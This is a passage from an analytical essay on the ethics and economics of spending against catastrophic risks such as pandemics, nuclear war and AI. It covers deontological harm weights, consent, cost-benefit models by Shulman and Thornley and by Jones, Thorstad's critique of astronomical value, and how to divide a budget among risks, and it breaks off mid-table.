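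No single value of w fits people's other judgments. Most people would let the bystander turn the trolley onto one person to save five, as with Parry's boulder, so w must be below five. But almost everyone condemns the surgeon who kills one patient to save five, which would require a w above five. One explanation is that the surgeon uses the patient's body, whereas the bystander would save the five even if the man on the other track weren't there. On this view, people have a right not to have their bodies, labour or talents used without their consent. That right would rule out a compulsory vaccine trial that killed 100 of its subjects, but not the raid, because the soldiers gain nothing from the neighbours' presence. Other deontologists object to any killing of innocent people and would condemn the raid too. So an analyst can't tell from the number of deaths alone whether a constraint forbids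 a measure.

Deontologists also disagree about how firm a constraint is. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) points out that Catholic moral theology has traditionally forbidden all intentional killing of the innocent, but other deontologists allow exceptions when there is no other way to avoid a catastrophe. Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls a rule that gives way at some point a threshold constraint. If the threshold is twenty lives saved for each life taken, A, which saves ten, is forbidden even when it is the only option. If the threshold is five, the constraint doesn't forbid A, but the legislators still have to weigh it against B.

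Thresholds offer much less protection when everyone is threatened. Cutting the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000 saves about 80,000 people in expectation, even if we count only people now alive. That is 800 lives for each neighbour the soldiers kill, so the raid would pass either threshold. But nobody can measure a change of one in 100,000 in the chance of extinction, and an official who wanted to use force would only need to claim a reduction that small. A threshold constraint can protect people here only if it also requires good evidence for the probability.

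### Whether cutting a programme counts as doing harm

The weight applies to deaths that the state causes, so it matters whether moving money away from people causes their deaths. If it does, every opportunity cost might need multiplying by w as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out McMahan's test for the withdrawal of aid. Someone who withdraws a protection merely allows harm if he provided it himself and it either needs more from him to continue or has not yet begun to work. Otherwise he does harm. For example, a man lets villagers die if he phones his accountant to stop him when he is about to give a tenth of the man's income to their starving village, but he kills his enemy if he pulls away a firefighter's net as his enemy falls towards it.

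By this test, a government that ends its own yearly grants for malaria drugs to pay for laboratory safety allows the resulting deaths, so they get no extra weight. A government that blocked another country's shipment of drugs would be doing harm, and the resulting deaths would get the extra weight. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think that removing a barrier to harm is worse than allowing harm but not as bad as doing it. On their view, some budget cuts might deserve a weight between one and w, but a decision not to start a new programme would get no extra weight, however many people the programme could have saved.

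### The case that only effects matter

James Rachels compares two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones comes to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thinks they behave equally badly and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Quinn replies that the cases show only that an unjustified killing and an unjustified failure to rescue can deserve equal blame. They don't show how much good it would take to justify each. I would give the same reply to anyone who used Rachels's cases to defend option A, because the dispute about A is over what could justify it.

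The LessWrong essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim* raises the harder objection that the difference between doing and allowing harm isn't important, in the right way, to the people who stand to be harmed. At w = 2, a woman who will die of the virus unless the soldiers go in counts half as much as a neighbour whom the soldiers would shoot. She may reasonably ask why, since both would lose their lives. A deontologist can explain the weight by saying that the two lives are worth the same but the neighbour has a stronger claim not to be shot than she has to be rescued, though this gives her no reason to welcome the weight.

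Psychologists have also questioned the intuitions behind the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When one plan would save 200 people for certain and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain plan. A second group faced the same choice described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under one plan and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die under the other. Only 22% chose the certain plan. If people dislike losses more than missed gains, the wording of a policy may influence how they judge it, and the distinction might be a product of the same bias.

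Kamm answers with the case of a driver who is rushing five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom before poisonous snakes overrun the town. He can arrive in time only by running over a healthy person in the road. All six stand to lose their lives, so aversion to losses can't explain why it still seems wrong to run him over. This suggests that the distinction isn't merely a framing effect. The experiment is still a good reason to distrust a poll that describes option A only as saving 900 people, or only as killing 100.

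Another objection concerns effects that nobody can foresee. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that almost anything we do will eventually lead to some deaths and prevent others, for instance by changing who is on the road at a given moment. Suppose option B, over the centuries, causes 10,000 such deaths and prevents 10,000. These cancel out at w = 1, but at w = 2 they leave a deficit of 10,000, far more than the 800 lives B was meant to save, and the legislature should do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that what matters is whether an action raises anyone's risk of harm, judged beforehand. Fitting safety equipment leaves no particular person more likely to die in a distant accident, so those deaths need no extra weight. Her reply preserves the harm weight only for foreseeable harm, such as the danger the raid poses to the people next door.

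### What counts as consent

If the people at risk actually agree to it, the main reason for giving their deaths extra weight disappears, and the more lethal option can rank higher as a result. Suppose the 100 who die under option A, the more lethal one, were informed volunteers for entering the laboratories unarmed. Their deaths would probably count as 100 rather than 200, and A would beat B by 900 to 800.

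Actual consent is hard to obtain from large numbers of people. If a measure needed the agreement of everyone it affected, a single person among a million could veto it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions how much people have really agreed, even implicitly, to the things we ordinarily think permissible. Some philosophers therefore ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, or which principles nobody could reasonably reject.

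This hypothetical consent can support either option, depending on what people know. Suppose the virus threatens a million people, including 1,000 who live near the laboratories. If people didn't know where they lived, everyone would prefer A, because it cuts each person's net risk of death by 0.09 percentage points, while B cuts it by 0.08. The economist John Harsanyi argued similarly that the parties to a social contract would choose utilitarianism. Once people know their addresses, each neighbour faces a 10% chance of dying in the raid, while A reduces the average person's risk from the virus by 0.02 percentage points more than B does.

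T. M. Scanlon's theory, which is based on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, gives the neighbours a strong case. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, discusses his example of Jones, who is suffering electric shocks that someone can stop only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast. Contractualists such as Scanlon hold that one should help Jones, even if the viewers' lost enjoyment adds up to more than his pain. A neighbour's 10% risk likewise outweighs any one person's 0.02 points. But if contractualists consider who would actually die rather than each person's risk, the neighbours' advantage shrinks, because people on both sides would die.

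After a democratic vote, the legislature can claim its own voters' authority to spend their taxes, but the neighbours live abroad and had no vote. Even at home, a majority has a stronger claim to accept a risk for itself than to waive the rights of the minority who will bear it. Judith Jarvis Thomson came to doubt that the bystander is permitted to turn the trolley onto a stranger, because few people would turn it onto themselves. Her argument would apply to voters who support a raid abroad but would never accept the same danger in their own city. William FitzPatrick replies that morality can't demand such extreme self-sacrifice, and that the reasons to limit the damage remain even if we wouldn't sacrifice ourselves.

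In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) finds it especially troubling to impose a risk of great harm on people who have not agreed to it, when someone else makes the decision and someone else benefits. Option A has all of these features. The kind of benefit also matters to him. He thinks a driver may slightly endanger pedestrians to get an injured person to hospital and spare him chronic pain, but not to make somebody's pleasure more intense. He concludes that measures against extinction should generally not raise the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. Knutsson doubts that positive value exists, so people who think that future happy lives matter greatly will find this limit too strict.

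### Liability and compensation

The 100 deaths may not all deserve the same weight. Some of the dead may have made themselves liable to harm by creating the danger, like the men who push a boulder at their victim. Suppose 60 of them were knowingly preparing to release the virus and 40 were neighbours. If only the neighbours' deaths get the extra weight and the other 60 count once each, A is worth 940 − 40w and ties with B at w = 3.5 instead of w = 2. If the deaths of the 60 don't count at all, A and B tie at w = 5.

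Liability is much less clear when nobody meant any harm. A researcher who ignored repeated leaks bears some responsibility, but a cleaner in the same building may have known nothing. Many catastrophic risks come from people who believe their work is safe or useful, so a government can't treat everyone connected with a dangerous project as an attacker.

A harmful measure costs more if its victims must be compensated. In *Compensating beneficiaries*, Eggert (2024) argues that victims of justified harm may still have a claim to compensation, even if they are better off overall. For example, a woman who loses a leg when soldiers rescue her from a massacre may still deserve compensation for the leg, even though they saved her life. Eggert compares the woman's position with the one she would be in if people had acted as they ought to, and not only with what would have happened without the rescue.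 Eggert adds that the rescuers need not be the ones who pay.

The ranking can depend on who pays compensation to the bereaved families. If it comes out of the safety budget, and the legislature can scale A down to stay within $100 million, then paying $125,000 for each death would erase A's lead over B at equal weights. A's total cost would rise to $112.5 million, so each $100 million would buy a net saving of only 800 lives. If the people who created the danger pay instead, the budget is unaffected and A keeps its lead. Either way, compensation paid after the raid does not make the neighbours volunteers.

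### Taxes, licences and other compulsion without injury

The harm weight has no effect on a coercive measure that kills nobody. Suppose a law that forced laboratories to obtain a licence would avert 820 deaths at the same total cost as B. It would beat B by 20 lives at every value of w. Someone who still prefers B must think that compulsion is bad in itself and say how bad, for instance that avoiding it is worth 30 lives. That value seems high when the law only makes some companies apply for a licence. It would be easier to defend if the law let officials search homes or close newspapers.

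A strict libertarian would object to the licence no matter how many lives it saved. If people have a right that nobody use their labour and talents without their consent, a duty to help others can't justify forcing them to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this view in which the right not to be coerced takes priority over any duty to aid.

The same objection applies to option B, which the legislature funds with taxes. Tax-funded spending is never consensual in the strict sense, because some taxpayers always object and the state will penalise them if they refuse to pay. B is consensual only in how it acts on the laboratories. But A costs taxpayers just as much, so the objection to taxation gives legislators no reason to prefer either option. It matters when they compare a public programme with a donor's voluntary gift, or with leaving the money with taxpayers.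 Even then, people who think that citizens owe each other some protection against catastrophe will give it little weight.

### Glanville and Pattison on setting priorities

*Prioritizing Global Responsibilities* (2024), by Luke Glanville and James Pattison, gives a more general account of how states should choose among global problems. It assesses several principles, including diversification, culpability, urgency, disadvantage and national interest, and concludes that states should prioritize the issues where they can help most effectively and where they can help the most underprivileged people.

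The rejected or less favoured principles would affect spending on catastrophic risks differently. Diversification would spread money over many threats, though diminishing returns already give a state that cares about effectiveness some reason to do so. Culpability would require a state to address the dangers it helped create first, even if it could save more people elsewhere. Urgency would favour a famine this month over a pandemic that may come in ten years, and a state that always followed it might never pay for prevention. National interest would leave shared dangers badly underfunded. If a country has 1% of the world's people and a project saves 800 lives spread evenly across the world, only eight of the people saved would be its citizens.

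Effectiveness and concern for the underprivileged can also conflict. One project might save 800 people in rich countries and another 700 in poor ones. The second ranks higher if the state values each life in the poor countries at more than about 1.14 times a life in the rich ones, so a ranking needs a weight of this kind. The weight would hardly matter for human extinction, because everyone would die and there would be no reason in the threat itself to favour one group, so effectiveness would decide most of the ranking. The weight matters more for lesser catastrophes, because a pandemic is likely to kill more people where there are few hospitals, and a famine after a nuclear war would do the most harm to people who can't afford food.

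A response can burden some people more than others even when the threat is the same for everyone. A lockdown that protects everybody may leave street traders without an income while office workers keep their salaries. A state that cares about the underprivileged therefore has a reason to compensate the traders or to choose another measure, even if the lockdown is the most effective option.

A related article, *Responding to Multiple Global Challenges* (Glanville and Pattison 2024), treats this choice about scarce resources as part of a three-tier account. States should decide how to prioritise with the resources they have, both in ideal conditions and in the face of political obstacles. They should also ask whether those obstacles, and the scarcity itself, are as fixed as governments claim. And they should stop contributing to the harms that they then have to address. Pattison's conference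 paper *Prioritizing Global Responsibilities* notes that part of the scarcity is voters' reluctance to pay for help abroad, which can change faster than a shortage of trained virologists can.

A larger budget can strengthen the case for force. Suppose the legislature raises its budget to $200 million and the three projects save different people. B and C together avert 1,300 deaths and cause none. A and B together avert 1,800 and cause 100, so they are better if each death caused has a weight below five. With $100 million, the limit was two. The limit rises because the state can now fund B in either case, and the remaining choice is between A and the weaker option C. This resembles Oberman's odd result that a war may be justified only for a state that has also paid for the aid it owes. If the killing is impermissible, no budget makes A acceptable.

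The duty not to contribute to harm may do more to reduce the need for such choices. States themselves keep nuclear arsenals and pay for some research on dangerous viruses. If 300 of the expected deaths in the example came from a state-funded laboratory, the state could avert them by ending the grant. That would save money without killing or compelling anyone, so the state could do it alongside whichever of A, B or C it chose.

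## Cost-benefit estimates of what governments should spend

A legislature has to decide how much to spend on catastrophic risks before it chooses between projects. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to make such decisions about road safety and air pollution. They put a monetary value on each death a measure would prevent and compare the total with the measure's cost. Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They conclude that the United States should spend far more on these risks than it does, even if it counts only the benefits to Americans alive today.

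### The case for a $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They take their main risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one occurring is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. At a constant rate, that is about 1.85% a decade. Since such an event would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

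Most of the programme Shulman and Thornley propose is about disease. It includes protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and a national network for finding new pathogens in waste water. The nuclear measures include taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and the AI money would go to research on safety and governance. The total is about $320 billion over ten years, with about $300 billion for biosecurity and at most about $10 billion each for nuclear and AI work. Shulman and Thornley raise this to $400 billion to leave a margin for error. They expect the programme to cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

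They price this reduction using the value of a statistical life, which is the total a population will pay for small risk reductions that together save one expected life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. American agencies infer the figure mainly from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

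Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's chance of dying by at least five ninths of that, or about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Shulman and Thornley then conservatively assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the higher of the two rates the White House tells agencies to use, the benefit falls to $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost. Americans alive in 2025 would get about 80% of the years of life saved. Their share of the benefit is $517 billion, still 1.3 times the cost.

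### How the result depends on the assumed reduction

Surprisingly, the 17% estimate plays no part in the sum. A high risk makes it easier to believe that the programme could remove 0.1 points, but the benefit depends only on how many points it removes. Here is the result for living Americans when that one assumption changes:

| Cut in the decade's risk | Benefit to living Americans | Benefit ÷ cost |
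|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $52 billion | 0.13 |
| 0.05 points | $258 billion | 0.65 |
| 0.1 points | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| 0.5 points | $2.6 trillion | 6.5 |

The programme breaks even if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by about 0.077 percentage points, or one chance in 1,300. Shulman and Thornley think the best estimate is 0.5 points. With that estimate, the main value of a statistical life, a 3% discount rate, and all Americans counted, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. To make a reduction of 0.1 points plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match ours in everything we know, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This thought experiment explains what the probability means but doesn't provide evidence that it is right.

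The result also depends on how lives are valued. Health economists often value a year of healthy life instead of a whole life. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley put the benefit to all Americans at $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers still cite, the benefit would be half as large and the programme as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test. They reply that the lower threshold dates from the 1990s and never had much justification.

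A favourable total also doesn't show that every part of the programme is worth funding. On their figures, $10 billion of AI work would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about one chance in 50,000, while $300 billion of biosecurity would need to cut it by about one in 1,700. But biosecurity has a separate justification that doesn't depend on guesses about unprecedented events. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has happened about once a century. If the biosecurity measures cut the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8%, they are worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than they cost. No comparable record exists for AI, so the case for that cheaper part of the programme rests entirely on judgment.

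### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers the risk from AI alone, beginning with a comparison to COVID-19. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP because they cut back on economic activity to avoid it. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade or two, so a comparable effort might be worthwhile. Jones admits that the analogy is loose, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

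Jones's other starting point is the value of a statistical life, which he takes to be $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year. Spread over ten to twenty years, that amount would be roughly 5–10% of income a year. A country should pay that much only if the money removes the whole risk, so he builds a model of how far spending reduces the risk.

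In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction at the end of a ten-year period. No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, another year's GDP half of what is left, and so on. Jones chose these numbers because they seemed reasonable to him, and didn't estimate them from the results of past safety work. The model then gives the share of GDP to spend in each of the ten years:

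| Assumption changed | Share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% |

When safety spending is more effective, the best budget can be smaller as well as larger, because a country that has already removed most of the risk it can has less reason to keep spending.

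Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he chose, such as 0% to 2% for the risk. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs, and zero in the 33.1% where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Fewer than 2% of runs fell in between, so the model hardly ever supports a modest programme. The 65.1% depends on the ranges he chose, so it isn't the probability that large spending is right. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Shulman and Thornley's programme includes about $1 billion a year for AI.

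These results are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. In the baseline, ten years of spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 to each person. But spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years comes to about $134,000, so the plan would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

The discrepancy seems to come from how the model counts time. Under Jones's approximate rule, some spending is worthwhile if ξ × T × WTP is greater than one. Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years, and WTP is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. But by these definitions, a year's GDP buys safety worth only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of a year's GDP, however many years the country takes to spend it. The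 model appears to count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the lost consumption from only one. Without the extra factor of ten, even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety in the baseline, and the best budget is zero.

If so, the average of 8.1% is also too high, because it comes from the same equation. The $100,000 figure is unaffected. A larger risk would restore the case for spending. The median answer in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and the other baseline values, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth of safety.

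### Other models of 2025 and 2026

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculate what a benevolent planner would pay to make advanced AI safe. Even with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year forever. The calculation compares a risky future with one in which the danger is gone, so the result is an upper limit on what safety could be worth. A government can't treat it as a budget until it knows how much safety the money would buy.

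*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. An analyst who thinks it might not can put a lower risk into the same models, whose results are sensitive to this change. Even in Jones's own version, the best budget is zero if the baseline risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

The more recent *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among building stronger models, safety research and serving customers. A regulator who wants more safety research can take computing power from customers, who then get less service, or from the work on stronger models, which then arrive later. In the main scenario, the regulator takes it from customers, mostly early on. Customers lose about two months' worth of service over an 18-month period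 of rapid progress, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

These reductions are far larger than the 0.1 points in Shulman and Thornley's programme, partly because Gan starts from a far larger danger. Gan describes them as results of a scenario built from risk judgments, not as estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The model is still useful for comparing sources of funding. Customers lose little from slower work on stronger models if the computers used for that work could not easily serve them afterwards, and a great deal if they could. In the main scenario, customers are the cheaper source of funding if they would get more than 63.5% of the computing power after the period of rapid progress.

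### The astronomical-value argument and why it overshoots

All the main results above would hold even if future generations didn't matter. Longtermists, who think that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, often give a different reason for preventing extinction. Their argument has three premises: the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will be good on average, and it is better if more good lives exist. If all three are true, even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction has astronomical value.

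Suppose that 100 trillion people will live if humanity survives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 100,000 lives in expectation. A government that valued each life at $7 million would pay up to $700 billion for that reduction. This is more than the $646 billion that Shulman and Thornley's whole programme is worth on their most cautious estimate, although the programme cuts the risk of catastrophe by a million times as much.

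They object that the argument supports far more than the extra spending its defenders usually recommend. A government that followed it would have reason to pay scientists large salaries not to work on technologies that carry even a very small risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, so that somebody would survive to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks.

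Shulman and Thornley think that no democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep it, because most citizens care only somewhat about whether future generations exist. They also see a moral objection to imposing it on people who reject it. Cost-benefit analysis rarely leads governments to charge citizens much more than a measure is worth to them, and American agencies already use it. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to using it in politics, even in private lobbying, because voters who suspect a hidden plan to sacrifice them for the future may refuse to cooperate at all.

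They expect this restraint to do little harm to the future. The best measures against extinction, such as AI safety research, also save present lives cheaply, so ordinary analysis would fund them anyway. Later measures achieve less because earlier ones have removed part of the danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus spreads and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance removes 0.5 percentage points. After the government halves one, halving the other removes only 0.25 points.

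A few projects, such as refuges for survivors, would greatly benefit people in the far future but hardly help anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would let the government fund these to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year. Longtermists could try to raise that figure by persuading people to give more.

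A policy's unpopularity doesn't show that it is wrong, as longtermists can point out, because people who don't yet exist have no vote. But Shulman and Thornley need only the weaker claim that a democratic government shouldn't impose the policy on people who reject it. Their confidence that voters will accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis is more doubtful, since they concede that most people find catastrophes hard to imagine and that politicians gain little by preventing them. If the risks were as high as many AI researchers believe, the same analysis could also require more spending than voters would accept.

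### Thorstad's challenge

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the astronomical-value argument without denying that future lives count. He argues that people who believe existential risk is very high should expect less benefit from reducing it, because a civilisation in constant danger probably has a short future.

He starts from a simple model of Ord's. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up v times each of these chances gives the expected value of the future:

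v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, but not the risk in later centuries. Our chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the rest, a total of v/r. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, and r cancels, leaving fv.

If v is the value of a century of human life, the future is worth 4v when the risk is 20% a century and 99v when it is 1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.1v in both cases. At 20%, the cut raises our chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth 5v. At 1%, it raises the chance by only 0.1 points, but survival is worth 100v. No reduction in this century's risk can gain more than v. A cut of one part in a trillion gains a trillionth of v, and Thorstad thinks lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

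The model also separates the two kinds of argument for safety spending. At a 20% risk, 0.02v of the gain comes in the present century and 0.08v in later ones. At a 1% risk, 0.001v comes in the present century and 0.099v in later ones. So a high estimate of the risk greatly strengthens the case for protecting people this century and slightly weakens the case based on the far future. Thorstad's result is therefore a problem for people who use a high risk to argue that safety is worth almost any price, but not for Shulman and Thornley's calculation.

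He considers several ways to rescue the argument. If the value of each century grows in proportion to time, cutting this century's extinction risk by a tenth gains 0.5v when the risk is 20% per century and 50v when it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the gains are 4.5v and 49,950v. Growth can therefore make safety astronomically valuable, but mainly for people who think the risk is already low. At a 20% risk, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century forever gains only five ninths of v, because humanity would still face an 18% chance of extinction each century.

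### If the danger is temporary

The best reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Ord and others think humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, when it has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to control that power. If we survive the next century or two, the risk may fall to a very low level and stay there, which would give us a very long future.

Thorstad's figures show how much this changes. They give the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, when the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period:

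| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny, the gain is 1,600 times the 0.1v in the simple model. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, this advantage disappears, because humanity would almost certainly not survive to reach the safe period.

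Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Technology created the danger, and more powerful technology may well increase it. Greater wisdom is a possible remedy, but he thinks its advocates haven't shown how it could make extinction hundreds of times less likely. Even a world government that cared about everyone would have limited effect. It would care about twenty times as many people as the government of a country with 5% of the world's population, so preventing extinction would be about twenty times more important to it. For China or India, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold.

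Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument for the time of perils. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, the risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the worst risks come from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids from the Earth could also send one towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although people who fear extinction usually say that societies spend too little.

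He sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single controller able to manage every other risk. This is a large gap, because many people who worry about AI expect it to transform the world within decades. If AI reduced the risk in every later century to 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would gain about 200v. But a permanent controller could also be a tyrant, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. To use this reply, a longtermist has to show that the controller would be reliable and benign.

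### Evidence that the money works

None of these models includes evidence that spending a given sum would reduce risk by the assumed amount. Shulman and Thornley suppose that $400 billion lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the first $310 billion lowers the risk from AI by about 0.0035 percentage points. Per dollar, the first reduction is more than twenty times as large. The two programmes address different dangers, so the figures needn't agree, but neither paper has data to show which is more accurate.

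The benefits of safety spending are hard to estimate, partly because catastrophes are rare. A government can count how many laboratories have adopted better filters or how often a monitoring network finds a known virus, but it has to guess how much each improvement lowers the chance of a disaster. For AI, even the intermediate measures of progress are uncertain. Gan allows for the possibility that safety research also makes models more capable, in which case some of the money would bring the danger sooner.

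Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), examines what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research will be. The regulator wants to guarantee both a maximum monthly risk and a maximum delay in development. In the main scenario, it can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the model assumes. A government that can't rule out productivity below that level should therefore decide in advance whether it would accept more risk or a longer delay.

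### Who pays and who benefits

Jones's model has one representative person, who pays for safety and receives all the benefit. Shulman and Thornley assume that every American faces the same risk, and they use one value of a statistical life for everyone. Because of these simplifications, neither analysis shows who would gain and who would lose.

The $400 billion programme costs about $1,200 for each American. If a life is valued at $7 million, the reduction in risk is worth about $1,960 to each of them after discounting, so the average person gains. But people with low incomes can't pay as much for safety. Someone whose own spending implied a value of $2 million would put the benefit at about $560. If the government charged everyone the same amount, she would be worse off by her own standard, even though the programme passes the usual cost-benefit test. A tax that rose with income could fix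 this, but the test doesn't require one because it only compares the total benefit with the total cost.

The result also depends on which countries the calculation includes. Shulman and Thornley count only American lives in their main figures, though they think there is a good case for counting foreigners too. A measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious assumptions, but it would be a bargain for a group of countries that shared the cost. So a cost-sharing treaty might achieve more than a larger American budget.

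### Where coercion would enter the sum

Neither Jones nor Shulman and Thornley include a separate cost for coercion. During COVID-19, some people stayed at home because they were afraid of the virus, and others because the government ordered them to. The 4% of GDP includes the losses from both. Someone who thinks a lockdown is worse than voluntary caution can't express this in the model unless the lockdown also costs more money.

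Deaths caused by a policy are easier to include, because agencies already consider valuing different kinds of death differently. The Environmental Protection Agency has recommended a higher value for preventing cancer deaths than for preventing accidental deaths. An analyst could likewise multiply the dollar value of each death the government causes by the harm weight, w. Suppose a compulsory version of the $400 billion programme killed 20,000 Americans at the start. At $7 million each, their deaths would raise the cost by $140 billion to $540 billion, and the programme would still pass because its benefit is $646 billion. At w = 2 the programme would fail, because the cost would be $680 billion.

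A cost-benefit analysis needs a way to price compulsion even when it kills no one. Shulman and Thornley's proposal to count citizens' moral commitments offers one. If each American would pay $10 a year to avoid a compulsory inspection scheme, the analyst would add $3.3 billion a year to the scheme's cost. People who think the scheme violates a right will reject this method, because it lets the government violate the right whenever the benefits are large enough. The method also measures only how strongly Americans object. If the scheme used force abroad, an analysis that counts only American lives would include the deaths of foreigners only if Americans were willing to pay to prevent them.

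## Models for dividing one budget among several risks

A government or foundation that has set its total budget for catastrophic risks still has to divide the money among them. Suppose a fund has $300 million for AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and other funders already spend $300 million on AI, $150 million on pandemics and $50 million on nuclear war. If the fund gave everything to the threat with the best unfunded project, it would soon be paying for weaker projects on that threat while better ones on the other two went unfunded.

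### Equal marginal returns

At the best split, the last dollar spent on each threat the fund supports does the same amount of good. If the last dollar spent on pandemics saved more lives than the last dollar spent on AI, the fund could do better by moving a dollar from AI to pandemics. A threat should get nothing if even the fund's first dollar there would do less good than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

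Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that total spending of Xᵢ on threat i does aᵢ × ln(Xᵢ) of good. The next dollar then yields the derivative, aᵢ/Xᵢ. The coefficient aᵢ measures how much good a proportional increase in spending does, so doubling spending adds 0.69aᵢ of good whether it starts at $10 million or $1 billion. If aᵢ/Xᵢ has to equal the same value, λ, for every threat, then Xᵢ = aᵢ/λ, so total spending on each threat, including other people's money, should be proportional to aᵢ.

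In this invented example, a is 4 for AI, 3 for pandemics and 1 for nuclear war, measured in thousands of expected lives. The three values add up to 8, and the new money brings the total to $800 million, so each unit of a should receive $100 million.

| | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Existing spending | $300 million | $150 million | $50 million |
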